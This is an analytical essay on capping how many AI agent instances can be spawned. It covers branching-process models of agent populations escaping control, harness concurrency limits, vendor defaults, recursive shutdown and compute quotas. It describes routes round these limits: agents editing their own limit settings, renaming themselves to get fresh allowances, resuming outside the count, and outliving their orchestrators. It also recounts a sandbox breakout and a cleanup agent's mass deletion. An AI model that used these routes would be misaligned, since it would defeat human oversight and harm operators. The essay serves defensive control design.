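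Takashita also simulated the process and counted a population as escaped once it reached 100,000 agents.

| Attempts per agent ($b$) | Approval rate ($p$) | Average started per agent ($m$) | Escaped in simulation | Escape chance as Takashita calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 55% | 1.1 | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| 8 | 11.3% | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
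| 8 | 12.5% | 1.0 | 0% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 13.8% | 1.1 | 20.9% | 19.9% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 3.0 | 97.4% | 97.4% |

The simulated and calculated columns agree closely except in the row at the threshold, where the correct value is 0%, not 1.1%. The equation converges very slowly at that point, and stopping the calculation after 200 steps gives about 1.1%, so this is probably a small numerical error, and it does not affect the argument.

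In the table, a harness can refuse most requests and still fail to contain the population. If each agent makes eight attempts and the harness refuses 86% of them, the population has about a one in five chance of escaping. Growth above the threshold can also be fast. At $m = 3$, the simulated populations that escaped took a median of 11 generations to reach 100,000 agents.

Takashita then adds a total budget. At $m = 2$, the population escapes 90% of the time without one, and a budget of 4,096 activations contains it in every trial. But "contained" means staying below 100,000 agents, which a population capped at 4,096 will always do. The result is true by construction, as Takashita's own explanation implies, and the trials add no evidence for it. This doesn't show that 4,096 is a safe number. The company's reviewers would need 34 working days to check that many runs. If the population doubled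 each generation and a generation took ten minutes, the agents would use up the budget in about a dozen generations, or two hours, before the four-hour cycle ended.

Takashita concludes that below the threshold "denial is unnecessary" and above it "denial is insufficient". Neither claim is a very good guide for setting a limit. Denial is what keeps $p$ small. If a harness stops refusing requests from agents that make eight attempts each, $p$ rises to 1 and $m$ to 8. The model does support the weaker claim that no single refusal matters much below the threshold. Above it, refusals still help, since lowering the approval rate from 37.5% to 13.8% cuts the chance of escape from 97% to 21%.

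### When approvals are not independent

The most important assumption is that the harness decides each request independently. Takashita acknowledges that a harness that remembers its refusals would violate this assumption. Copies of one faulty agent tend to send nearly identical requests, and a consistent harness gives them all the same answer. Suppose the harness approves 10% of the kinds of request it receives and each agent makes eight attempts. If approvals are independent, $m$ is 0.8 and the population dies out. If the harness always treats the same request alike, there is a 90% chance that it refuses every attempt and the fault spreads no further. There is a 10% chance that it approves every attempt, in which case the population grows eightfold each generation and passes 100,000 in the sixth, even though the average approval rate is still below the threshold.

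The approval rate is also unlikely to be low or constant when people decide. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Those prompts cover all kinds of commands, most of them probably harmless, so the figure is not an approval rate for starting agents. If the same rate applied, agents that made two attempts each would have an $m$ of 1.94, and the population would almost certainly escape.

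Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and replaced one of the permission prompts they saw with a clearly dangerous command. The testers approved about 83% of these commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more prompts. A growing population sends more requests, which would raise the approval rate and make the population grow faster. For agents that make 1.1 attempts on average, a rise from 83% to 95% would move $m$ from 0.91 to 1.05, across the threshold.

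An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. An approval rate of 11% would keep $m$ below 1 for up to nine attempts per agent. That is much better, but a classifier's decisions are probably not independent, because it tends to treat similar requests the same way. If it approves one harmful request by mistake, it will probably approve copies of that request too.

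### Populations that die out can still be large

Staying below the threshold does not keep the numbers small. One founding agent starts $m$ others on average, those start $m^2$, and so on. Including the founder, the average total is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

At $m = 0.5$ the expected total is two instances per founder, at 0.9 it is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. This determines how many tasks people at the company can hand out. At $m = 0.5$, they could start 60 agents a day and expect 120 runs in total. At 0.9, they could start only 12 for the same total.

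Actual totals vary widely around that average. With eight attempts per agent and an $m$ of 0.9, the standard deviation is about 28, almost three times the average of ten. About 38% of founders start no subagents, while a few lead to hundreds. An operator would therefore still need a rate limit or a budget to cap the rare large trees.

New founders can also keep such a population going indefinitely. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) models agents that escape from an authorized population and copy themselves without permission. Monitoring removes the escaped agents fast enough that each leaves an average of $m$ successors, where $m$ is less than one, so every escaped lineage dies out. But if $F$ new agents escape in each generation, the escaped population settles at $F/(1-m)$. If the authorized population is growing, the escaped one eventually grows at the same rate. Suppose the authorized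 agents double each generation from a single founder, each produces 0.01 escaped agents per generation, and each escaped agent leaves 0.5 successors. After 20 generations there are about a million authorized agents and 7,000 escaped ones. In this model, limiting the number of authorized agents also limits the number of escapes, and that limit may be easier to enforce than controls on agents that have already escaped.

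Cadotte also shows why measuring $m$ in a test of one type of agent can mislead an operator. In one example, two lineages each shrink by a quarter per generation when alone, but each reproduces faster when the other is present, perhaps because one has credentials and the other has computing capacity. Starting with one unit of each, the combined population grows to 128 in 15 generations, whereas either lineage alone would shrink almost to nothing. The parameters are invented, so the example shows only that this can happen. Measuring $m$ from the logs of the whole deployment avoids the problem. A value rising towards 1 would be a useful warning even in a system with hard limits.

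### What a count leaves out

All these formulas treat instances as interchangeable, but instances differ in speed, in permissions and in the harm they can do. Anthropic sells a faster mode for some of its models, with separate rate limits, so two instances of the same model can do quite different amounts of work in an hour. A limit strict enough for agents that can send payments would waste most of the company's capacity for searches, while one suited to searches would let far too many payment agents start.

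GitHub, the code-hosting platform, already uses weighted limits for requests to its programming interface. According to its *Rate limits for the REST API*, most requests that read data count as one point, and most that change data count as five. A token bucket can work in the same way if riskier starts use more permits. The bucket must then be able to hold at least as many permits as the riskiest type of agent requires, or agents of that type could never start.

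One natural way to weight runs is by review time, the unit in which Naito's condition measures capacity. The company's 720 reviewer minutes a day come to 90 per working hour. Suppose a search run takes two minutes to review, a coding run six and a payment run 30. A bucket that holds 60 review minutes and gains 90 an hour still allows a burst of ten coding runs and a steady rate of 15 an hour. Over a four-hour cycle it releases at most 420 review minutes, enough for 210 search runs, 70 coding runs or 14 payment runs. Reid and colleagues similarly advise organizations to set reviewers' maximum load separately for each level of risk.

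Review time is a poor guide to harm, though. A payment may take one minute to check and still empty an account, while a long research summary could take an hour to check and do no damage if it is wrong. A company that wants to limit the damage from a fault needs a second way to count agents against the limit, based on what each agent could do before anyone stops it.

### Charging for authority instead of starts

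Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes to charge for risk at a different moment. Agents may start as many subagents as they like inside a sandbox, an isolated environment in which they cannot cause the harm in question. The whole tree shares one risk budget, $\delta$, and the system deducts from it only when it gives an agent the power to do something irreversible, such as deploying code or making a transfer. If $a_i$ is an upper bound on the probability that the $i$th such grant leads to a catastrophe, and the system keeps

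$$\sum_i a_i \le \delta$$

then the probability of any catastrophe is at most $\delta$. This follows because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. It does not require the agents to fail independently, which makes it sturdier than the branching model.

With a budget of 5% and a charge of 1% per grant, the system can grant authority five times. If it charged for every start instead, the tree could contain only five subagents, even if most of them only proposed ideas. Wang compared the two rules in 200,000 simulated episodes, in which an agent generated several candidate solutions and acted on the one that looked best. The best permitted number of candidates was five when every start used some of the budget and 14 when only the final action did, and the second rule gave results about 6% better. The episodes were artificial and involved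 no real agents, so the 6% is weak evidence about actual products. Still, it seems right that a limit on starts discourages exploration even where exploration is harmless.

The weakness is that each $a_i$ has to remain valid given everything that led to the request, including why the agent chose that particular subagent. Suppose half of all candidates are harmless and the other half cause harm with probability 2%, so the average risk is 1%. If an agent tends to request authority for the difficult cases, and those are the risky half, then setting $a_i$ to 1% counts only half the true risk. Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate such probabilities for deployed agents. The sandbox also has to hold, as it did not for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

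The number of agents still matters under a system that charges for authority. Wang models agents with authority as a branching process in which each one has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each passes authority to 0.6 others on average, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.2%. If each passes it to 1.4 others, the chance is 52%. Making the agents 500 times safer cuts the first figure to 0.0025% but the second only to 51%, because a population that keeps growing will eventually produce a catastrophe, however rare catastrophes are. In practice a budget or a lack of computing power would end the growth at some point, but within the model, making agents safer does not remove the need to limit how many have authority. Wang also keeps separate limits on computing and concurrency for the sandboxed agents, which could otherwise multiply without end.

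For now, a company would probably do best to count each agent toward the limit using a few coarse weights tied to permissions. The harness assigns each agent's tools, so it can set the weight without estimating probabilities or relying on the agent's own description of its task. An agent could start with read-only access at the lowest weight, and the harness could add the difference to the count if the agent later asked to make payments. The company would still have to choose the weights by judgment, but it could raise the weight of any type of agent whose planted faults its reviewers often miss.

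## Setting limits in the agent software

Once the company has settled on 15 starts an hour and a burst of 10, some software has to count the starts and refuse any over the limit. The harness is the obvious place to do this, because every request for a subagent already passes through it.

### One request, step by step

In Claude Code, an orchestrator requests a subagent by calling a tool named Agent with a task description and, usually, the type of subagent it needs. Anthropic withholds this tool from nearly all subagents at the depth limit, so they cannot request more. When an agent does call the tool, the harness applies any rules that forbid certain types of subagent and checks how many subagents are running. If 20 are already running, the call fails, and the error message includes an instruction not to retry. Otherwise the harness starts the new subagent, saves its transcript in a separate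 file and counts it toward the limit of 20 until it finishes.

The software doesn't check the limit when a finished subagent resumes or when the user starts a copy of the conversation by hand, though both count toward it. Agent teams and workflows have their own limits, and a mode called ultracode is exempt. More than 20 agents can therefore run at once without anyone evading the limit. Each session also has its own count, so a developer with three sessions open could have 60 agents running. Anyone building such a check should list every way an instance can start running, including resumption, and count them all together.

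The harness also needs to log what it does. For agents that Anthropic hosts, Anthropic's *Reference* lists events for the creation, start, idling and termination of each agent's thread, and an error event for when the server refuses to start a workflow. From the times of these events, an operator could work out the actual exposure after an incident, which is the number of instances that started between the fault and the shutdown. Refusals are also worth logging because a task that is running normally may rarely reach the limit, and a sudden run of refusals could be the earliest sign of a runaway orchestrator.

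Logs help only if they are kept until someone notices the fault. Claude Code deletes subagent transcripts after 30 days by default. If a fault went unnoticed for 81 days, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police may have, the early transcripts would be gone before anyone looked. Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* that the program also used to lose transcripts without warning when the disk was full, and that it has displayed a warning since July.

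### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

The simplest limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions, but a model may not follow it. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* suggests telling an agent to describe a planned workflow and wait for approval before starting it, but warns that nothing enforces this. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026), an engineer who works on Anthropic's automated testing systems, says one such sentence works about 80% of the time. If ten agents each followed an instruction 80% of the time, independently, the chance that all ten did would be 11%. A counter in the harness works whether or not the model cooperates, and text hidden in a web page can't raise its limit.

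Claude Code reads its agent limit from a setting that can be stored in a file on the developer's computer. The agent also edits files there, so it might be able to change its own limit. Anthropic has been making this harder. Claude's file tools ask the user before editing settings files, and on October 30, 2026, Anthropic extended this check to the local copy of settings that an organization manages centrally (Anthropic, 2026). In a release dated the next day, Claude Code began to reject a stored copy that fails verification. These changes protect settings in general, not agent limits in particular. Asking the user is also weaker protection than blocking the edit, because users approve nearly all the prompts they see.

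Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a stricter separation. The rules run under a different administrator's identity and, for high-risk systems, on a separate machine. An agent may request permission but can't change the resource limits, the audit log or the shutdown channel. If a rule is missing or the log is incomplete, the system denies the request. Yang hasn't built the system, and a failure of the rule service would block every new agent. That drawback seems acceptable for starting agents, because a late start rarely does much harm.

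The software that counts starts also has to identify who made them. Malhotra points out that if agents state their own identity, an agent that has used up the allowance for "Sachin" can call itself "Sachin two" and get a new allowance. In Malhotra's design, a proxy beside each session holds the real credentials and stamps every outgoing call with an identity that the agent can't edit. When the agent launches a job on the company's computing cluster, the cluster records that identity on the job, and any job that this one starts inherits it. All the descendants can then share one token bucket instead of each having its own.

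### What the products allow

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents automatically in a software project, for instance when somebody reports a bug. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* lists its default limits as of May 2026, and OpenAI's *Subagents* lists those of Codex as of June. OpenClaw describes its limits in *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Microsoft's agent-building tool, Copilot Studio, had no built-in limits as of February 2026, according to *Control 2.17*, a guide for financial firms.

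| Product | Default limits | Who can raise them | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | One agent assignment, one start of another workflow | The workflow's author | To prevent exponential growth |
| Claude Code | Three generations of subagents, 20 running at once | The user | To prevent runaway growth |
| Claude Managed Agents (hosted by Anthropic) | One generation, 25 threads at once | Anthropic describes no setting for it | None given |
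| Codex | One generation, six open threads | The user | To limit token use, delay, load on the user's computer and unpredictability |
| OpenClaw | Five generations, five active children per agent | The user, up to 20 children but no more generations | To prevent runaway fan-out |
| Copilot Studio | None built in | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Similar limits can have quite different effects. The limit of 25 threads in Managed Agents includes idle ones, and a subagent's thread stays open until the developer archives it. If no threads are archived, a session can have only 25 subagents in total, whereas in Claude Code a place becomes free as soon as a subagent finishes. But a hosted agent can also write a workflow, a program that runs many agents in the background, and those agents don't count towards the 25. Workflows are on by default. A developer can cap their cost with a spending budget,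 which has to be in place when the session begins.

OpenClaw's limit of five children applies separately to each agent, including nested orchestrators, so five generations could add up to 3,905 agents running below the first, unless the program's separate limit on overall concurrency stops them sooner. At the highest settings, with 20 children each, the total could reach about 3.4 million.

GitHub gives the most explicit reason for its limit, which is that letting each agent start several more produces exponential growth, whereas a maximum of one "ensures linear progression". That is correct, but a chain in which each agent starts one successor can continue indefinitely unless one of GitHub's other controls stops it. For example, issues and comments that a workflow posts through GitHub's own bot account don't trigger further workflows.

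Anthropic has changed the depth limit in Claude Code twice in half a year. In June, Anthropic (2026) introduced nested subagents with a cap of five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". The July 21 release added the cap of 20 and, as Ishikawa reports, turned nesting off by default. The default is now three levels. If every agent starts four subagents, five levels allow a tree of 1,365 agents, one level allows 5 and three allow 85. Changes this large suggest that Anthropic chose the limits more by trial and error than by calculation.

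Microsoft's customers have to write their own limits. *Control 2.17* advises allowing at most two or three levels of delegation, halting automatically after a set number of consecutive failures (three, for example), and capping the total money a chain of agents can move. Writing these limits itself lets a firm fit them to its own reviewers, but the firm also has to find any bugs.

Of these documents, only *Control 2.17* mentions human oversight as a reason for limiting delegation, and even it doesn't base its numbers on how much reviewers can check. The vendors write about cost and runaway growth, so there is no reason to expect their defaults to match what people can check. With 20-minute runs, Claude Code's cap lets a single session start 60 agents an hour, or 480 in a working day, which is four times the 120 that the company's two reviewers can handle. Codex's six threads allow 144 a day,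 which happens to be close to the reviewers' limit.

### When an agent reaches the limit

Claude Code refuses to start agents beyond the limit. The model then does the work itself or asks the user to raise the setting, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026). Refusal is simple and leaves no backlog, but it shifts work back to the agent that requested help. A reviewer that can't get a verifier has to test its own findings, which loses the independent check the verifier was meant to provide.

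A queue is better for legitimate work because every subagent eventually starts, but that includes the subagents of a faulty orchestrator. With a burst of 10 and a rate of 15 starts an hour, 400 unwanted verifiers would take 26 hours to start, and requests from other tasks would be stuck behind them. If nobody looks at the queue in that time, the limit will only delay the damage. It would help to set a maximum queue length, give each request an expiry time, and send an alert when the queue grows unusually long.

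The harness can also slow agents down without stopping them. GitHub enforces a 10-second gap between agent assignments and a 5-second gap between starts of other workflows, and nobody can switch these off. The assignment gap matters only after an author raises the maximum number of assignments above the default of one, and even then five assignments take only about 40 seconds. GitHub aims to prevent bursts and spread the load, and a fixed delay this short does little more than that. Over a four-hour oversight cycle, a 10-second gap permits about 1,440 starts. A gap that began at 10 seconds and doubled after every start would permit 11, but it would also make a legitimate job that needed 30 subagents impractical.

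Asking a person is the only response that can distinguish a large but legitimate job from a runaway one. GitHub lets a workflow's author require approval from named reviewers before the workflow starts another. Frequent requests wear reviewers down, so it makes sense to ask rarely, perhaps only when a task has used up its daily allowance. Someone also has to be available to answer. When Codex runs unattended, an action that needs new approval fails, just as if it had been refused.

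Stopping the whole tree is the most drastic choice, and the only one that affects agents already running. Pausing it is a gentler version that preserves the work while somebody investigates, whereas a hard stop can leave a change half-finished. In Managed Agents, workflow runs pause when the session reaches its spending budget and resume when the developer raises or removes the budget.

The best response probably depends on how often agents reach the limit. Busy but healthy tasks will routinely reach a concurrency cap, so a refusal or a short queue is enough. Reaching a total budget should be unusual, so pausing the tree and calling someone seems worth the interruption.

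### Subagents that outlive their orchestrator

Suppose an orchestrator has started 20 subagents, and an engineer notices a fault and stops only the orchestrator. The subagents keep working. The cap of 20 doesn't stop them, because the harness checks it only when something tries to start another agent. If the subagents can start their own subagents, they can fill each place that becomes free, up to 60 an hour with 20-minute runs, for as long as the depth limit allows. If they hang, they occupy every place, and the engineer can't start an agent to repair the damage. Opening a new session with a fresh count would solve that problem, but then 40 agents could be running.

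Claude Code had a fault of this kind. Users can set a maximum dollar cost for a session, but until the July 21 release, reaching it did not stop background subagents. Ishikawa reports that the program now blocks new subagents at that point and stops those already running. Managed Agents still requires care, because a user's interrupt stops the agent but "ends no workflow run", so a run may pause and later resume.

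The concurrency caps that Reid and colleagues recommend for this situation limit how many orphaned agents can exist at once, but ending those agents requires recursive shutdown or a limited lifespan.

Recursive shutdown means that stopping an agent also stops every agent below it. The harness should first block new starts anywhere in the tree, because otherwise an agent near the bottom can start a replacement while the harness is still stopping the ones above it. The harness should then stop all the descendants, discard their queued requests and check that nothing with the tree's identity is still running. An inherited stamp like Malhotra's makes that last check much easier, because the harness doesn't have to rely on each parent's record of its children.

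Stopped agents also have to stay stopped. In Claude Code, a subagent that Claude stopped can start again when another agent sends it a message, and resuming it skips the concurrency check. A subagent that the user stopped restarts only when the user resumes it. This difference is sensible for everyday work, but it means an operator shouldn't leave an emergency shutdown to the orchestrator.

A lifespan is a time limit after which the harness ends an agent no matter what its orchestrator is doing. It works even if nobody has noticed a fault. GitHub ends an agent's work after 20 minutes by default, and Codex gives each worker in its batch jobs 30 minutes. GitHub checks its separate "stop-after" field only before an agent's job begins, so the field prevents late starts but doesn't end a job in progress.

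If every new agent gets a full lifespan, a tree of agents can run much longer than the limit set for each one. With a limit of 20 minutes and three generations of subagents, each agent could start a successor just before its own time ran out, and the last would finish almost 80 minutes after the first began. If subagents inherited their parent's deadline, the whole tree would end within 20 minutes. Somebody would then have to extend the deadline for long jobs or split them up. A lifespan limit also doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do in its first minute.

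### Allowances that refill

Malhotra's argument for budgets begins with a cleanup agent that was supposed to delete unused workloads from a computing cluster. One step in its script returned nothing, so the delete command ran without a filter and matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, affecting about 20 engineers. Some of the workloads were long training jobs that may not have saved their progress. The agent was using Malhotra's credentials, and Malhotra was allowed to delete workloads.

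An agent can be given an allowance for harmful actions, such as deletions, that refills like a token bucket. It needs no approval while it stays within the allowance. The usual response would be to remove its permission to delete, but Malhotra objects that the agent will eventually have a legitimate reason to delete something, and a person will then have to approve it. A yes-or-no permission either blocks some legitimate work or allows enough deletion to cause a disaster.

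After the incident, a neighboring team built a check that the cluster runs on every deletion, allowing a fixed number per hour for each kind of resource in each section of the cluster. People can bypass it in exceptional cases, but the bypass doesn't work inside an agent's session, so an agent has to ask a person to run the command. Malhotra estimates that such a limit would have stopped the cleanup after a few tens of deletions. At the rate the agent was deleting resources, a cap of 30 would have taken effect after about 14 seconds, long before anyone could have found the right window and typed a command. The estimate is plausible, but Malhotra gives no figures on how much damage agents did before and after the change.

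A single agent did all the damage, so a limit on subagents would not have saved any of the workloads. Preventing this kind of damage requires a separate limit on what each agent may delete, send or spend.

Counting starts was more useful as an alarm in a second case. Another of the team's agents opened an investigation whenever a test job failed. One morning the number of investigations per hour rose far above normal. No limit blocked them, but the system paged the engineer on call, so people noticed the problem sooner. Each investigation looked reasonable by itself, but dozens of the failures came from the same infrastructure fault. The engineers added an instruction to group matching failures before opening separate investigations, and the agent followed it when the pattern recurred.

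Refilling allowances are weakest against faults that nobody notices, because the allowance keeps refilling while the fault continues. Malhotra suggests sorting actions by how they fail. An agent may switch a skipped test back on by itself, because if that is a mistake, the build turns red and somebody fixes it. Skipping a test needs a person's approval, because if that is a mistake, the build stays green and a bug can reach production. Malhotra also asks whether the agent could undo the action itself and how bad a mistake would be. By these standards, a company could let agents start read-only searchers from a refilling allowance, since a surplus searcher wastes few resources and is easy to stop. Agents that can send payments should come out of a fixed budget that only a person can renew.

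## Enforcing limits through compute quotas and cloud providers

A budget in the harness depends on the software that keeps the count, but an outside provider can also enforce a limit. Every agent instance needs inference, the computation in which a model turns input into output, and many companies buy inference from a model developer or a cloud company. The provider meters inference on its own servers to bill for it. If an agent rewrites its settings file, or a subagent outlives its orchestrator, the provider still meters its next request.

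Anthropic lets customers divide an account into workspaces and set a limit on each, by hand or through a program. An agent with an administrator's key might therefore be able to raise the limit on its own workspace, up to the ceiling Anthropic sets for the whole organization. If a company runs an open model on its own computers, no outside provider meters its inference.

### What model providers limit

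Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and caps what an organization can spend in a month. These were the standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026:

| | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 4,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| New input tokens per minute | 2 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Output tokens per minute | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
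| Spending per month, all models | $500 | $1,000 | $200,000 |

"New" input excludes cached text, which Anthropic has already processed and can reuse. Agents send much of the same text again at every step, so much of their input can go uncounted. In Anthropic's example, a customer whose input is 80% cached can send 10 million tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million. Each model or family of models also has a separate allowance. On the lowest tier, the nine allowances Anthropic lists add up to 16.5 million new input tokens a minute.

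The spending cap is the closest thing to a total budget. When an organization reaches it, all requests fail until the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic grants a higher limit sooner. If an agent run costs a dollar, the highest cap allows 200,000 runs a month, which the example company's two reviewers would need more than six years to check. Because the cap renews every month, a fault that lasted 81 days, the longest possible delay in the false police tip case, could use up as many as four months' caps. Customers can set a lower spending limit, which is probably a better safeguard for most companies than their tier's cap.

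### From tokens to agents

Suppose each agent makes $q$ requests a minute and uses $i$ new input tokens and $o$ output tokens. If the provider allows $R$ requests, $I$ input tokens and $O$ output tokens a minute, the number of agents that can run at full speed is

$$N = \min\left(\frac{R}{q},\; \frac{I}{i},\; \frac{O}{o}\right)$$

The limits in the next table are Anthropic's for Opus 5.5, but the four kinds of agent are invented. The first two kinds do the same work and differ only in how much of their input is cached.

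| Kind of agent | Requests per minute | New input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Agents on the lowest tier | Agents on the highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, 80% cached | 4 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Heavy, 95% cached | 4 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Light | 4 | 2,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 3,250 |
| Mostly waiting for other programs | 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

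A compute quota limits the total activity of AI agents, not their number. The same quota can support anywhere from 100 to 4,000 agents, and a technical change such as better caching can double how many it supports.

Even these limits do not cap the number of instances. The harness can start a thousand heavy agents on the lowest tier, and the provider will refuse only the requests that exceed the quota. The agents then wait and try again, so on average each works at a tenth of its normal speed. This gives people more time to react, but it also slows the agents doing sound work and any agent that an engineer starts to repair the damage. Retrying can make the shortage worse, because OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit.

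The example company could set a much lower quota for its own workspace. Its five heavy agents need 100,000 new input tokens a minute, but that quota would also be enough for 50 light agents or 200 waiting ones. A further limit of 20 requests a minute would hold the light agents to five but still allow all 200 waiting ones. A quota on inference therefore works best against agents that call the model constantly. It does little to stop an agent that starts a destructive command after a single call, and no plausible token limit would have stopped Malhotra's cleanup agent.

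### Sessions, machines and gateways

Some cloud services limit something closer to the number of agents. AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), hosts customers' agents in isolated sessions. According to AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an account can by default have 5,000 active sessions in each of two US regions and 2,500 in each other region. It can start 25 sessions a second, so it could reach 5,000 in 200 seconds. If each session lasts 20 minutes, the account can start 15,000 an hour in one of those two US regions, a thousand times as many as the company's reviewers can handle.

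A session isn't quite the same as an agent instance, since up to 20 agents can share a session on one type of hosting. By default, AgentCore ends a session after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total. This would keep an orphaned agent from running forever, although eight hours is long enough to do a lot of damage.

DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, limits how many agents a customer can create. Its *Inference Limits* lists a maximum of 15 on the lowest tier and 120 on the highest standard tier, plus a daily limit on creation. These agents are services that a customer sets up, such as a website chatbot, so one agent may well handle many conversations at once.

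Companies that run their own harness on rented virtual machines are subject to different quotas. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes a token bucket that lets an account launch 1,000 machines immediately and two more every second. An account could therefore launch 29,800 machines in a four-hour oversight cycle, unless it first reached a separate quota on running machines. Each machine could run many agents if the model runs elsewhere.

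If the company also runs the model on rented processors, the number of agents depends heavily on the chip. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding-agent sessions on AI hardware to measure how many agents the hardware can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per processor for NVIDIA's GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200. A quota of eight processors would support 460 agents on the GB300 and 11 on the H200.

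A company can also meter requests itself by sending them all through a gateway, a server between its agents and the models or tools they use. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting* gives the example of a limit of ten requests per ten minutes. Under that limit, a gateway that counts in fixed windows could let an agent send ten requests at 12:09 and ten more at 12:11, while one that counts over the previous ten minutes would reject the second ten.

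Gateways can divide traffic more finely than a provider's account limits do. In AWS's version, a company can set a separate rate limit, enforced with a token bucket, for each combination of destination and caller's role, according to HKU SPACE's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*. If every agent in a tree carried the same tamper-proof identity, as in Malhotra's design, a gateway could plausibly apply one limit to the whole tree. The gateway would still be counting requests, but a runaway tree could no longer use up everyone else's allowance.

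### How limits rise

Providers raise their limits quickly and ask few questions. OpenAI automatically moves an organization to a higher tier once it has bought enough credit. According to the software vendor Respan, a new organization can use 1 million tokens a minute on OpenAI's flagship models, and 40 million after $500 in purchases, without contacting support staff. Anthropic also promotes customers automatically, based on their usage history and account standing. Customers can request more once they use at least half of their current limits, according to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. None of these criteria concerns whether the customer has enough people to review what its agents do.

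At the time of Claude 3.5, Anthropic required customers to make a deposit and wait 7 or 14 days after their first purchase before reaching the higher tiers. Its current rules mention no fixed wait. For oversight, a waiting period is more useful than a payment threshold, because a faulty or misused account can spend $500 in minutes but can't shorten a two-week wait.

OpenAI limits how fast traffic grows. Once an organization sends 1 million input tokens a minute, it should increase its traffic by no more than about 50% every 15 minutes, or OpenAI may refuse requests even if they are within the quota. The rule protects OpenAI's servers but is far too loose for human oversight. A four-hour oversight cycle contains 16 such steps, enough for 657-fold growth, and traffic could go from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute in two and a half hours. The design is still promising, because a limit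 of 50% growth per oversight cycle would give people a chance to examine each increase before the next one.

Providers have little commercial reason to offer anything that slow. OpenAI says it limits use to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage server load. DigitalOcean also wants to share resources fairly, and Anthropic keeps new customers on lower limits partly to prevent fraud. All of these are reasons to ration computing while it is scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. But providers earn money from use, and they sell ways around the rationing. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers large customers capacity on top of their rate limits.

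Cloud providers tend to raise their limits when more capacity becomes available. Renascence reports that AWS raised the default for AgentCore from 1,000 sessions to 5,000 in its two main US regions. According to AI Radar, AWS did this so that customers could expand without first requesting an increase. But the change also removes an occasion for somebody to ask why a customer needs so many agents. Few customers seem to need them. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of the Claude Code users it studied ran only one or two sessions at a time, although it did not count the subagents inside each session.

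### A quota that stays the same

A fixed compute quota allows more AI agents to run as technology improves. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The figures differ because running agents depends on more than raw calculating speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also accounts for a chip's memory and how fast chips communicate with each other, both of which have improved in newer chips.

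The ratio of the two figures is about 1.8, so a company with a fixed quota of computing power could run roughly 1.8 times as many agents after a year if its hardware improved at the average rate. If its provider instead gave it a constant share of total capacity, 100 agents would become 460 in a year, with the same two reviewers. By Naito's formula, if runs grew 4.6-fold a year, doubling the number of reviewers would give them only five and a half more months before they fell behind.

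Li expects the growth in capacity to slow, and a single company need not grow as fast as the world's hardware. But some parts of the industry are growing faster. Epoch AI also estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic's lowest tier has room for 20 times the example company's five heavy agents. If the company's use doubled every month, it would fill that tier in a little over four months.

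Token quotas have risen quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit for new paying customers from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000 (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). At the time, Anthropic's top standard tier allowed 2 million input tokens a minute. Its lowest standard tier now allows the same for most models. A rule that relied on "the lowest tier" to keep deployments small would have weakened considerably in little more than a year without anyone amending it.

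The number of agents a compute quota allows depends partly on which model they run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone setting a quota should therefore start from the number of runs that people can review, and recalculate the quota whenever the model or the hardware changes.

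### What a provider can see

A model provider knows which account sent a request, when it was sent, which model answered it, and how many tokens it used. The request also contains the agent's instructions and recent work, so the provider could often infer the task, although confidentiality terms and the volume of text limit how much anyone reads. But an ordinary request does not have to include a record of which agent started which, so a hundred requests from one orchestrator's subagents can look much like a hundred from unrelated users of a customer's chatbot.

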